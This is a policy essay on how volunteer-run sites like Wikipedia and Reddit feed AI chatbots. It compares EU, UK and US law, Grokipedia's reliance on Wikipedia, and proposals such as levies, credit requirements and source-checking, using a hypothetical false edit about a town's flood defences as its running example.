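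Hidden corruption is the hardest case to judge. The Irish experiment suggests that a slanted summary of a court decision could influence later rulings without any judge noticing. Slanted history articles on the Croatian Wikipedia misled readers for years, which is serious, but Croatia went on functioning and joined the European Union in that time. False medical advice on Reddit could injure people, though probably in scattered cases that would not show up in national statistics.

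So on the evidence so far, none of the three failures meets the American test. AI could change this for corruption, because one bad edit can now reach the users of several chatbots at once.

### Substitutes, and Grokipedia

Whether the sites are critical also depends on what could replace them. Wikipedia's rules forbid original research, so in principle every fact in it exists somewhere else. For example, the statistics office will still publish Tarnbeck's population if the article disappears. Wikipedia's editors add the work of finding, comparing and summarising sources on millions of subjects, which no other human-edited reference work does at that scale. Few Reddit threads matter much, but some contain information that may exist nowhere else, such as a person's account of living with a rare disease.

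AI might do the summarising instead of volunteers. On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its chatbot Grok writes. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased.

Much of Grokipedia's content came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its dataset carried Wikipedia's licence notice. These were on average 90% similar to the originals, and the articles without the notice were 77% similar. For *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), Hadad, Loru and colleagues downloaded nearly 875,000 page addresses in the week of the launch and matched almost every article to a Wikipedia page with the same title.

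Grokipedia's choice of pages also followed the activity of Wikipedia's readers and editors. Hadad and colleagues estimated that, with other features held constant, a Wikipedia page in the lowest of four readership bands had a 0.5% chance of inclusion, and a page in the highest band had an 83% chance. The pages Grok rewrote tended to have many references and recent disputes. The Tarnbeck article, with its two regular readers, would almost certainly have been missing, although Wikipedia is hardest to replace on such subjects. Grokipedia has grown since, so the town may have a page by now.

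The researchers mapped who does what to whom in 395 popular articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found much the same pattern in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia's rewritten versions. But Grokipedia's introductions praised Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth more than Wikipedia's did and dwelt less on controversy. A language model did the scoring, and the study did not test whether either encyclopedia was accurate.

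*What did Elon change?* also compared the two encyclopedias' sources. Grokipedia cited twice as many as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable, and they included 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Part of the reliability measure comes from ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, whose judgement Musk disputes, so it can't settle that dispute, though Stormfront would do badly on most other measures too. Grokipedia also relied more on user-generated content than Wikipedia did, so it partly depends on volunteers elsewhere.

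Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. In the first four weeks, 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits. Using Grok as the reviewer avoids the delay of human review, but it also removes the independent volunteers who might disagree with its decisions.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) observes that later versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. But a model that has learned from Wikipedia can write an article without copying its sentences, so less similar text doesn't prove that Grokipedia is independent. A proper test would check whether Grokipedia can keep little-known pages correct after Wikipedia's editors stop updating theirs, and nobody has run one. For now, Grokipedia can replace Wikipedia during an outage, but it is doubtful that it could do so if Wikipedia declined, and it doesn't protect against errors it has already copied.

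### The case for the label and the case against

The best argument for classing the sites as critical infrastructure is the danger of corrupted content, even if people would survive an outage. There is a precedent in the Department of Homeland Security's decision to class US voting systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russia's interference in the presidential election. It did so largely because hidden manipulation could do national harm while every machine kept running. The label could also bring volunteers help that they can't get alone. Intelligence agencies have information about foreign campaigns that Wikipedia editors can't see, and the EU directive lets governments give critical entities training, exercises and money.

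Opponents of calling these sites critical infrastructure worry that it would dilute the term. Auburn (2025), an issue brief on the American use of the term, argues that thirty years of widening it have made it harder to set priorities. The inclusion of petting zoos as critical infrastructure supports that view. If Wikipedia qualifies because many people use it and would miss it, so do Google Maps and the larger newspapers.

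The objection about control is more serious. Under the EU directive, authorities can inspect and audit critical entities and order them to fix breaches, and entities can request background checks on people in sensitive roles. These powers make sense for a water company, because people agree on what clean water is. A government that could order Wikipedia to become more resilient against false information would gain influence over what counts as false. American officials, who have no such power, have already asked for the names of Wikipedia editors in a dispute over bias.

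The label would also do little about the most likely failure, because a government can protect a server but can't make someone in Tarnbeck care about the town's article. The case against the label is stronger, at least as the label is now defined. Wikipedia is infrastructure in Frischmann's sense but fails the legal test, and governments can share warnings or give money without the label.

### The Digital Services Act

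The EU's Digital Services Act sets the heaviest duties the sites face today. It applies to online services generally, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these larger services must assess the risks they create for elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of annual revenue, which would be about $12 million for the Wikimedia Foundation.

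In April 2023, the European Commission included Wikipedia in the first group of very large online platforms it designated under the Digital Services Act. Wikipedia was the only one run by a non-profit, according to *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*, an account of the first year by Rogers, a Wikimedia Foundation lawyer. An outside firm, Holistic AI, then audited Wikipedia and found only minor breaches, according to *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024).

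The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, lists Wikipedia with 151.1 million monthly users in the EU. Wikipedia's entry records only its designation, whereas every other service from the first group has since received at least a request for information, and some have paid large fines. The lack of recorded action is weak evidence that Wikipedia complies well, because regulators may see little risk there or may be busy with TikTok and X.

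The law doesn't fit volunteer moderation well. The Foundation must assess and reduce the risk that false articles pose to elections, but it leaves the articles to volunteers, so it can do little more than offer them tools and training. The act also defines content moderation as something the service provider does. It is unclear whether that definition covers a Reddit moderator who deletes a post on her own judgement, under rules she wrote.

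Fahy, Trogrlić and van Hoboken (2025), in *Critical legal analysis of the application of European election disinformation regulation*, found that Wikipedia's rules already match much of EU policy on disinformation. Both define disinformation by the intent to deceive, and Wikipedia editors stopped accepting the pro-Russian site SouthFront as a source in 2020, before the EU banned it. This comparison concerns written rules. The Croatian edition had the same basic policies, but its administrators ignored them.

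Planet Wikimedia's *How the Wikipedia model can help improve platform regulation* (2026) summarises the project's final report, which recommends that the Commission explain how responsibility is divided between a host and its users, and consider an exception for encyclopedias when it revises the law, by November 2027. An exception would save the Foundation money, but would also end the yearly outside audit of a site that many AI systems use as a reference.

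Meanwhile, an American regulator has put opposing pressure on the Foundation. Fahy and colleagues note that in February 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission wrote to the large platforms, including the Foundation, describing the EU's rules as censorship.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed Reddit, with 57.2 million EU users, and ChatGPT, with 159.1 million, under the EU's strictest digital safety rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated. The extra duties start for both in January 2027. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but classed it as a search engine because it can search the web.

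Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the designation to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and to let outside researchers request data about this. Researchers could then answer questions such as why citations of Reddit collapsed in August. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure that the designation covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web, which is how many people use it. OpenAI might have to assess these answers as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the point. No other stand-alone chatbot has been designated.

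### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also puts extra duties on the largest services, which it calls Category 1. A service is in Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain, or more than 7 million if users can also share other people's posts. These services will have to let adults verify their identity and avoid users who haven't verified theirs.

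On a social network this mainly means seeing fewer anonymous strangers, but on Wikipedia it could stop editors from correcting each other's work. Suppose the builder's consultant verifies his identity, softens the paragraph on the Tarnbeck flood, and chooses to block unverified users. If the site had to apply that choice to editing, the volunteer who remembers the flood could not restore the text without giving up her anonymity.

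In May 2025, the Foundation and a volunteer known as Zzuuzz sued the government over the rules that set the thresholds. They argued that the thresholds were irrationally broad and would catch a low-risk site. In August, Johnson (2025) dismissed the claim in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*. But the judge warned that his ruling gave ministers and the regulator, Ofcom, no "green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's work, and that the government might have to change the rules if they did.

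The warning seems to have influenced Ofcom, which decided in July 2026 that Wikipedia was not in Category 1. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for the Foundation, says the decision relied on a novel reading of the law and still regards a later designation as an existential threat. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* puts Wikipedia on a list of services near the threshold, which carries no extra duties. Reddit is in Category 1.

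ChatGPT's search function is in Category 2A, the class for large search services, and its duties don't cover conversations that involve no search. Ofcom is still consulting on several of the extra duties, including identity verification, and expects services to meet them from 2027. The Foundation's lawsuit delayed the register by about a year, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

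### Section 230

US law mostly protects the sites. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, no "provider or user" of an online service counts as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. Someone defamed by a Wikipedia article can sue the editor who wrote it but normally not the Foundation. A New Jersey court dismissed a literary agent's claim against the Foundation on this ground in 2008. Because the law covers users, it can also protect a volunteer moderator who leaves a disputed post up. A separate clause protects people who remove material in good faith.

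Section 230 does not protect a company that helps to create the text. A search engine that shows a sentence from Reddit is passing on someone else's words, but a chatbot that blends that sentence with four other pages writes a new one, and many lawyers doubt that Section 230 covers it. Courts have not settled the question. In the best-known case so far, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. AI developers may therefore have less protection than Wikipedia, but someone harmed by an answer still has to show fault and damage.

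### What the AI Act requires, and the gap

The EU's AI Act is the only law here written for the companies that train on the text. It requires them to summarize their training content using a template that the Commission published in July 2025. A developer names the large public datasets it used and lists the websites that supplied the most scraped text, usually the top 10%. Wikipedia and Reddit should appear in the summary of any developer that scraped them heavily. The summary won't show how many times the model trained on each site, which can matter more than the site's size. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

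| Law | Wikipedia | Reddit | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Full duties since 2023 | Full duties from January 2027 | ChatGPT's search from January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | General duties only, on the watch list | Category 1, with some duties still under consultation | ChatGPT's search only |
| US Section 230 | Immune for users' text | Immune for users' text | Unsettled for text a model writes |
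| EU AI Act | No duty as a host | No duty as a host | Summary of training content, copyright policy |

A couple might ask a chatbot whether Tarnbeck floods, read that the town once had "some flooding", a claim that came from the consultant's edit, and buy one of the riverside houses. In Europe the Foundation has to show an auditor every year how it limits this kind of manipulation. If the couple used ChatGPT and it searched the web, OpenAI will have a similar duty from January, but that duty covers risks to society in general, not the accuracy of one answer. If the model had learned the claim in training, its developer might have to disclose that it used Wikipedia, but none of these laws would require the developer to check the claim, say where it came from or correct it after the volunteer restores the paragraph.

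EU data protection law gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected, and regulators can apply it to chatbots, but the right does not extend to towns. Tarnbeck's residents can edit the article, but they have no equivalent way to correct the model.

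## Proposed obligations and incentives

Researchers, charities and the sites have proposed duties that would fill some gaps in existing law or give the volunteers more support. Most of these duties would fall on AI developers.

### Paying for upkeep

The Wikimedia Foundation asks AI companies to credit Wikipedia and help pay for it, according to eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay*. People donate so that anyone can read the encyclopedia, and some of their money is now spent on serving crawlers. In *Mining the commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) say that donors are unwittingly subsidising proprietary AI.

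Developers can answer that the volunteers chose a licence that allows free commercial reuse. The Foundation takes account of this by charging companies for the load they cause and the service they get. According to heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots*, occasional use of Wikimedia Enterprise is free, heavy use costs money, and nobody pays royalties for the text.

Contracts are also more dependable than gifts. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that Google gave the Foundation more than $10 million before becoming a customer, but it could have stopped giving at any time. They also point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among Enterprise's partners, although some customers stay anonymous.

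### Do the deals close off a commons?

Khattar and Kostakis think the Wikimedia deals "look uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing off of common land in early modern England that ended villagers' right to graze animals there. Volunteers cannot allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones, and AI companies turn that work into models they own. If the Wikimedia Foundation came to depend on a few of these companies, they could influence it by threatening to leave.

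Khattar and Kostakis want a "commons levy" on high-volume AI use, but they say that payment becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, concentrated and negotiated without real community oversight.

When the Foundation announced the service in March 2021, it promised in an essay that Wikimedia's projects would always be free to reuse, and it called commercial reuse an important way of distributing knowledge (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2021). It also promised non-exclusive contracts, no restrictions on existing services, and free access for volunteers who need it (quoted on downes.ca).

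The Foundation is right on the main point. Villagers lost their grazing to enclosure, but anyone can still download all of Wikipedia for free. Tarkowski and Valdelli reserve the word "enclosure" for Reddit and Stack Overflow, which closed off access so they could sell it. The Foundation has started slowing certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), so some heavy users get less than before. That is easy to defend as long as researchers and archives can still get the text in bulk.

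Google had been paying the Foundation since 2022, so Khattar and Kostakis are also wrong to write that it began pursuing these deals only after scraping had become unsustainable and Jimmy Wales had, in November 2025, publicly urged AI companies to pay. Amazon and Meta were also partners before the Foundation named them in January 2026, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. The early dates undermine the idea that the Foundation made the deals in an emergency, but they support the complaint about secrecy, because editors did not know that Amazon and Meta had signed up.

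The Wikimedia Foundation's May 2025 policy only partly addresses concerns about its commercial deals. It requires the Foundation to publish the annual revenue and costs of Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service, but not the prices it charges. The policy caps commercial income at 30% but sets no limit for a single customer, so one company could in theory supply nearly all of that income. The board usually gets seven business days to review an unusual contract before it is signed, and ordinary editors get no say.

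Khattar and Kostakis propose a cap for each customer, and they want some of the money set aside for smaller language editions, community governance and support for contributors. The current policy, due for review by 2028, sends all of it to the Foundation's general fund. The cap would cost almost nothing while Enterprise brings in only 4% of revenue. At that size, the deals help keep the commons open. The warning about dependence would matter much more if Enterprise grew towards its limit.

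### Credit and links

Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) states that AI systems must be required to credit their sources. An earlier version of the organization's plans had treated credit as a preference. Developers often reply that a language model cannot identify where it learned something. Creative Commons attributes this to developers' design choices.

That answer is fair for retrieval, where the system can identify the pages it fetched, but less convincing for pre-training, where many pages may have contributed to one fact. In 2025 the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training text of its Olmo models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the passage was in the training text, but not that the answer came from it.

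In its October 2026 court brief, the Wikimedia Foundation asks for credit only where a chatbot retrieves and reproduces pages. Rijo reported that its lawyers told the judge neither side had explored deeply how retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". *Commons Captured* (2026) argues that Wikipedia's licence provides no way to enforce credit against AI systems. A contract can require more than the licence, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Enterprise customers have to cite the source, according to heise online, whereas copyright law can't make anyone give credit for a bare fact such as Tarnbeck's population.

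Links may also do little good, since only about 1% of people click one inside a Google AI summary. In its talks with Google, Reddit asked for more than links, proposing that Google encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). A chatbot could similarly encourage its users to contribute to Wikipedia by showing an edit button beside each fact. A developer could test this cheaply by showing the button to half its users and counting the good edits that follow.

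### Creative Commons' preference signals

In June 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote Wikipedia's licence, proposed a softer tool called CC signals, which would let the owner of a collection attach a short machine-readable request to it. Owners could choose up to two of four conditions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *CC signals* (2025) summarises three of them as credit, some kind of payment, and a contribution to the wider ecosystem. The fourth is that the resulting AI system should be open. For example, a historical society might ask developers who train on its photographs to name the archive and to support open collections in general.

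Creative Commons expected its signals to be legally binding in some countries and only a matter of good manners in others. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online education, objected that the signals turned sharing into a transaction. He also argued that they let people pretend a law against AI use existed, and then offered developers ways around it.

Creative Commons has since accepted half of this criticism. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reported community feedback that preferences without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". Creative Commons could not simply add AI conditions to its licences, because they cover only copyright and forbid extra restrictions. Its supporters are also divided, perhaps irreconcilably, between those who regard any control beyond copyright as a betrayal of the open movement and those who think such control is essential.

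Creative Commons now plans a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and knowledge projects set terms for access to whole collections. Companies that copy in bulk could face conditions, while public-interest uses such as research would face none. According to *CC Signals* (2025), the contribution option that Creative Commons worked on for the RSL standard is meant to let developers support a whole community, not only pay one site.

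Conditions on access work only if the owner controls who can get the material. A library with the only digital copy of a map can ask a company to agree to terms first. Wikipedia can't do this, because anyone who downloads the free copy may pass it on under the open licence. Tarkowski and Valdelli want all large-scale AI use of the commons to depend on commitments to support it by 2030, but their plan faces the same problem unless governments or the developers themselves agree to it.

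### Checking fresh edits and reporting bad ones

Carlini and colleagues proposed a day's wait for Wikipedia's bulk copies, and the same rule could apply to chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that used only text at least a day old would avoid most of the bad edits that volunteers eventually revert.

The delay would make a chatbot worse at news, since a user who asks who the new pope is needs the current article. It also would not protect against a bad edit that nobody notices. The better rule for a quiet page is to open the source in the footnote and check whether it supports the sentence. This takes more computing, but a developer could start with the pages its system fetches most often. Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages are fetched repeatedly for related questions, so checking one of them would protect many answers. Wikimedia Enterprise already supplies data quality signals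 with its articles, which could help developers decide which sentences to check.

Tarkowski and Valdelli also want developers to share what they learn from their users. A developer could tell Wikipedia's editors which subjects people ask about, where coverage is thin, and which answers contradict reliable references. It would make sense to add suspected manipulation to this list, because a developer can see the same odd recommendation in answers to thousands of people, which an editor looking only at the page cannot.

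Users' questions are private, so a developer would have to share totals for each page and leave out rare questions that might identify someone. The volunteers' time is a bigger difficulty. If a developer flagged 1,000 pages a week and each took 20 minutes to check, the volunteers would need 333 hours a week. Open-source projects have a similar problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and written by AI. A useful report would quote the disputed sentence and the source that contradicts it, so that an editor could check it in a minute or two.

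Tarkowski and Valdelli's call for transparency also covers how developers use text from the commons. European law is already set to require developers to name the sites they scraped most. A fuller disclosure would include how heavily a model trained on each site and how often the chatbot retrieves pages from it. Developers regard this information as a trade secret, and a list of the sites they use most would help people who plant text. But marketing firms already sell estimates of which sites chatbots cite, so volunteers may know the least about how their own sites are used.

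Neal Reeves, who has studied ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia, calls for a "new social contract" between AI developers and volunteer-run sites in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*. It would give the sites more power over their material but still allow developers to train on it.

### What platform companies could owe

During the 2023 protest, Reddit's moderators asked the company to keep the outside tools they used affordable. A year earlier, Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor had estimated that the moderators worked at least 466 hours a day, which would have cost about $3.4 million a year at market rates, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The true value is higher because the estimate covers only work that appears in the moderation records. The estimate is a rough minimum for what Reddit could reasonably spend on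 tools that its moderators choose themselves.

Reddit can answer that it already builds moderation tools and gives moderation bots free access. Moderators would reply that Reddit decides which tools to keep, and that BotDefense disappeared after a decision they had no part in.

Bot figures, such as a regular estimate of fake posts from a random sample, are easier to provide. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, announced by Senator Chris Coons and colleagues in 2021, would have opened platforms' data to approved researchers, but Congress did not pass it. Companies might resist publishing bot figures because others can use them against the company. Twitter told investors that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake, based on samples that its staff checked by hand, and in 2022 Elon Musk used doubts about that number to try to get out of buying the company.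 The figure would be harder to dispute if an outside auditor drew the sample, and publishing it would reveal less to spammers than publishing a list of rules.

Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 that people should bargain over their data through organisations that represent them, much as unions represent workers. The RSL Collective does something similar for websites, but no equivalent represents the people who write the posts on them.

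When Reddit sold shares to the public in 2024, it set aside 8% for users and moderators, who could buy at the same price as large investors. Since 2023 it has also paid some users cash for posts that others reward with "gold". Neither scheme gives contributors any say over data contracts. An elected panel could review the terms that matter to contributors, such as credit and what happens to deleted posts, and leave the price to the company. The company would have to share confidential drafts with the panel, but Stack Overflow might have avoided some of the protests of 2024 if it had asked its contributors first.

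### Payment and unpaid motivation

Sharing money with volunteers could weaken the reasons they already have for contributing, an effect psychologists and economists call "crowding out". Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying for blood discouraged people who gave it out of generosity.

In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published two experiments on small payments, both run in Israel. In one, students answered 50 quiz questions, and some were paid for each correct answer. In the other, pupils collected for charity door to door, and the researchers paid some of them a commission separately from the donations.

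| Experiment | No pay | Low pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: average correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekels an answer) | 34.7 (1 shekel an answer) |
| Charity: average shekels collected by each pair | 239 | 154 (1% commission) | 219 (10% commission) |

Low pay produced the worst results in both experiments. Higher pay produced better results than no pay in the quiz but not in the charity collection, which is closer to volunteering.

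Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim directly by asking students in Sweden to become blood donors, and published the results in 2008. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the $7 to charity instead. The payment had no significant effect on men. But in 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of real blood donors and found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased donations. Many of those rewards were gifts and vouchers rather than cash.

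Experiments on Wikipedia support recognition as an incentive. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt picked 200 of the most active editors and gave half, chosen at random, a "barnstar", a thank-you badge that editors award each other. Over the next 90 days, the editors who got one did 60% more work than the others. Jana Gallus found that a symbolic award made newcomers to the German edition about 20% more likely to be active the following month.

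Dividing the data money equally among volunteers would be a poor idea, because Enterprise's profit comes to $14 or $15 a year for each of them, a token payment of the kind that did harm in Israel. Larger payments for each article could lead someone to produce hundreds of articles with a chatbot for the money. The Swedish result suggests that spending the money on something the volunteers care about, such as better tools or small-language editions, would carry less risk.

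None of these experiments covers the most common case today, in which a company earns money from volunteers' work and the volunteers receive nothing. Jankowski et al. cite scholars who fear that reuse by large platforms will alienate Wikipedia's editors from their work. The protests on Stack Overflow show that some contributors feel this way, but nobody has measured how many stop writing for this reason.

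### A levy on AI companies

Paul Keller of Open Future wants governments to make AI companies pay for the whole supply of public knowledge. He first proposed a levy on commercial AI services in *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) and developed the idea in Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*. A company would owe the levy when it sells an AI service, whatever it trained on. Keller argues that nobody can trace most of what a model has learned to particular authors, and that a model has little measurable commercial value until somebody sells it.

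He sets three conditions. The money must reach people and institutions outside the copyright system, including Wikipedia and similar projects. Part of it must pay for public AI, meaning models and services that are publicly funded and accountable to the public. Research and open-source models must be exempt. He would still let sites set their own terms for retrieval, because they can control access to their pages.

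A hypothetical 1% levy on AI services with sales of €20 billion would raise €200 million a year, roughly the Wikimedia Foundation's total annual revenue. Wikipedia's share would depend on how many newspapers, libraries, museums and broadcasters also qualified.

Other versions of the idea would leave Wikipedia out. A working paper from the Indian government in December 2025 proposed payments linked to AI companies' revenue, but Keller points out that they would go only to registered rights holders. Josef Drexl, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Society, suggests adding the money to what creative professionals have received from similar payments over the past five years, according to the society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. That avoids having to prove whose work a model used, but a volunteer who has never registered with a collecting society would get nothing. Koboldt, in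 *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a levy that depends on what a model can do.

A levy would need a workable definition of an AI service, which is getting harder to write as companies build AI into ordinary software. Companies might pass the cost on to users. Foreign governments might also retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

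### Public funds, protected status and control

Khattar and Kostakis also propose public funding and official status. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group, recognised Wikipedia as a digital public good in early 2025. Khattar and Kostakis want governments to go further and treat such projects as digital public infrastructure, so that international bodies can help finance them. They cite OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, which received about $2,000 a year in donations when the Heartbleed bug was discovered in 2014. The emergency funding that followed soon ended. Germany now has a permanent body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, which has spent more than €20 million maintaining open-source software.

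Funders may want a say in the content. Khattar and Kostakis worry that influence drifts towards "those who can threaten to walk away", and this applies to governments at least as much as to companies. In July 2025 the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reports that Wikipedia's American critics make the same accusation and have questioned its non-profit status, and that repressive governments elsewhere have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies. A subsidy would give such governments a gentler way to apply pressure.

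Drexl proposes funding the press through a citizens' levy like Germany's broadcasting fee, with voters rather than ministers deciding each year which publishers receive the money. Publishers would have to meet quality standards and win a minimum share of the vote. Knowledge sites could take part in a similar scheme, but someone would still have to write the standards, and partisans would campaign for and against Wikipedia every year.

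Governments can fund volunteer-run websites without controlling them, but safeguards need to be in place before the money arrives. A law could fix the amount for several years, an independent body could distribute it, and the Foundation could cap each government's share of its budget, as Khattar and Kostakis suggest for companies. Funding servers and software also carries less risk of state control than funding articles.

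Special legal status could also be unfair to less familiar projects. According to a Wikimedia policy post on longform.social, lawmakers often make exceptions for Wikipedia because they know it, but may make none for other shared projects, such as OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a comparison

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, already divides duties between companies and volunteers. It came into force in December 2024. Most of its duties start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026.

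Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a door lock containing OpenSSL is responsible for the security of the whole lock, including the free code it did not write. If it finds a flaw in that code, it must tell the people who maintain it and share any fix it develops. Breaking the main rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A non-profit that supports the free software counts as a "steward". It needs a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the law. The first draft was much less clear about this, and lawmakers added the steward category after open-source groups protested.

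Nobody appears to have proposed the same division for knowledge sites. Under such a division, an AI developer would be responsible for the text it builds into its product and would have to report errors to the site and correct its own answers. The Wikimedia Foundation would have light duties as a steward, and editors would have none. Current EU law leans the other way, because the Foundation faces a yearly audit over the risks of false articles, while a chatbot that answers without searching may not face one.

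The comparison has limits. An engineer can show that a flaw exists by exploiting it, but no test can settle how much space an article should give to a flood. A fix for OpenSSL works for everybody, whereas a developer that sent "corrections" to articles about itself or its rivals would have a conflict of interest. The maker of a lock can replace the known version of OpenSSL inside it, but a language model contains no separate copy of the Tarnbeck article to replace. The law would also need an official to decide which statements were defective, which again risks state control.

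A narrow version would avoid most of these problems by covering only errors that anyone can check, such as a population figure that doesn't match the official table or a cited source that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. Editors would still settle disputes about balance.

### Stronger checks by the communities

Volunteers can also change their own rules. In January 2009, after Wikipedia had briefly reported the deaths of two living US senators, Jimmy Wales called for a system that holds back edits by new users until an experienced editor approves them. The German edition had introduced such a system for all its articles in 2008. English Wikipedia eventually decided to use a similar check only on selected pages.

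Opponents feared that the delay would put off newcomers and create a backlog. Chau Tran, Kaylea Champion, Benjamin Mako Hill and Rachel Greenstadt tested this in a 2022 study of 17 language editions. The system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight. It seems to have discouraged some people without accounts, but its effect on the overall amount and quality of contributions was moderate at most. The data predate chatbots, however, and a flood of machine-written edits would make the queue much longer. An edition could limit the rule to sensitive subjects, such as medicines and living people, and to pages that AI systems fetch often, if developers disclosed which pages those were.

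Disclosure rules are less burdensome. Tags on machine translations let Korean Wikipedia's editors see how much text was waiting for review, and other communities could ask people to tag AI-assisted edits in the same way. Dishonest contributors will ignore such a rule, as some paid editors on English Wikipedia have ignored a similar one since 2014, but it gives volunteers a simple reason to remove undisclosed AI text when they find it.

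### One false sentence

Suppose that on 3 March the builder's consultant adds this sentence to the Tarnbeck article: "A flood wall completed in 2022 has protected the riverside ever since." There is no wall, and the county budget he cites in a footnote is real but doesn't mention one.

Under today's rules, the filters pass the edit because it looks ordinary. The volunteer who watches the page is away and doesn't remove the sentence until 26 March, 23 days later. If two people a day ask a chatbot whether Tarnbeck floods, 46 people may hear about the wall. A developer copies the page for training on 20 March, so a later model may repeat the claim long after the article is corrected. Nobody tells the 46 people or the developer that the sentence was removed.

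| Proposed duty | What would change |
|---|---|
| Developers pay for upkeep | Nothing, unless the money pays for checks on little-read pages |
| Developers credit and link | The answers name Wikipedia, but at a 1% click rate probably none of the 46 looks |
| Developers wait a day | Two of the 46 are spared, and the training copy still has the sentence |
| Developers open the cited source | All 46 could be spared, if the budget is online |
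| Developers disclose their sites | Nothing for the 46, though editors learn which models may have copied the page |
| Developers report mismatches | An editor could remove the sentence within days, before the training copy |
| Platforms publish bot figures | Nothing, because the consultant is a person and the page is on Wikipedia |
| Platforms pay contributors | The consultant might earn a share |
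| Governments impose a levy or provide funds | Nothing, unless the money pays for checks on little-read pages |
| Governments grant protected status | Nothing |
| Communities approve edits first | The sentence waits, then appears if the reviewer looks only for vandalism |
| Developers correct known errors, as under the Cyber Resilience Act | The developer has to fix its own answers once somebody reports the error |

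Reading the footnote helps these 46 people more than any other duty, and it requires no new money for Wikipedia and no official to rule on what is true. Reporting the mismatch then helps everyone else who uses the page. Both duties work only if a program can open the source and the source doesn't support the claim. If the consultant first persuades a local news site to print a story about the wall, the footnote will support the sentence and the check will miss the error. Someone who lives by the river could still recognize it, but only if she reads the page.
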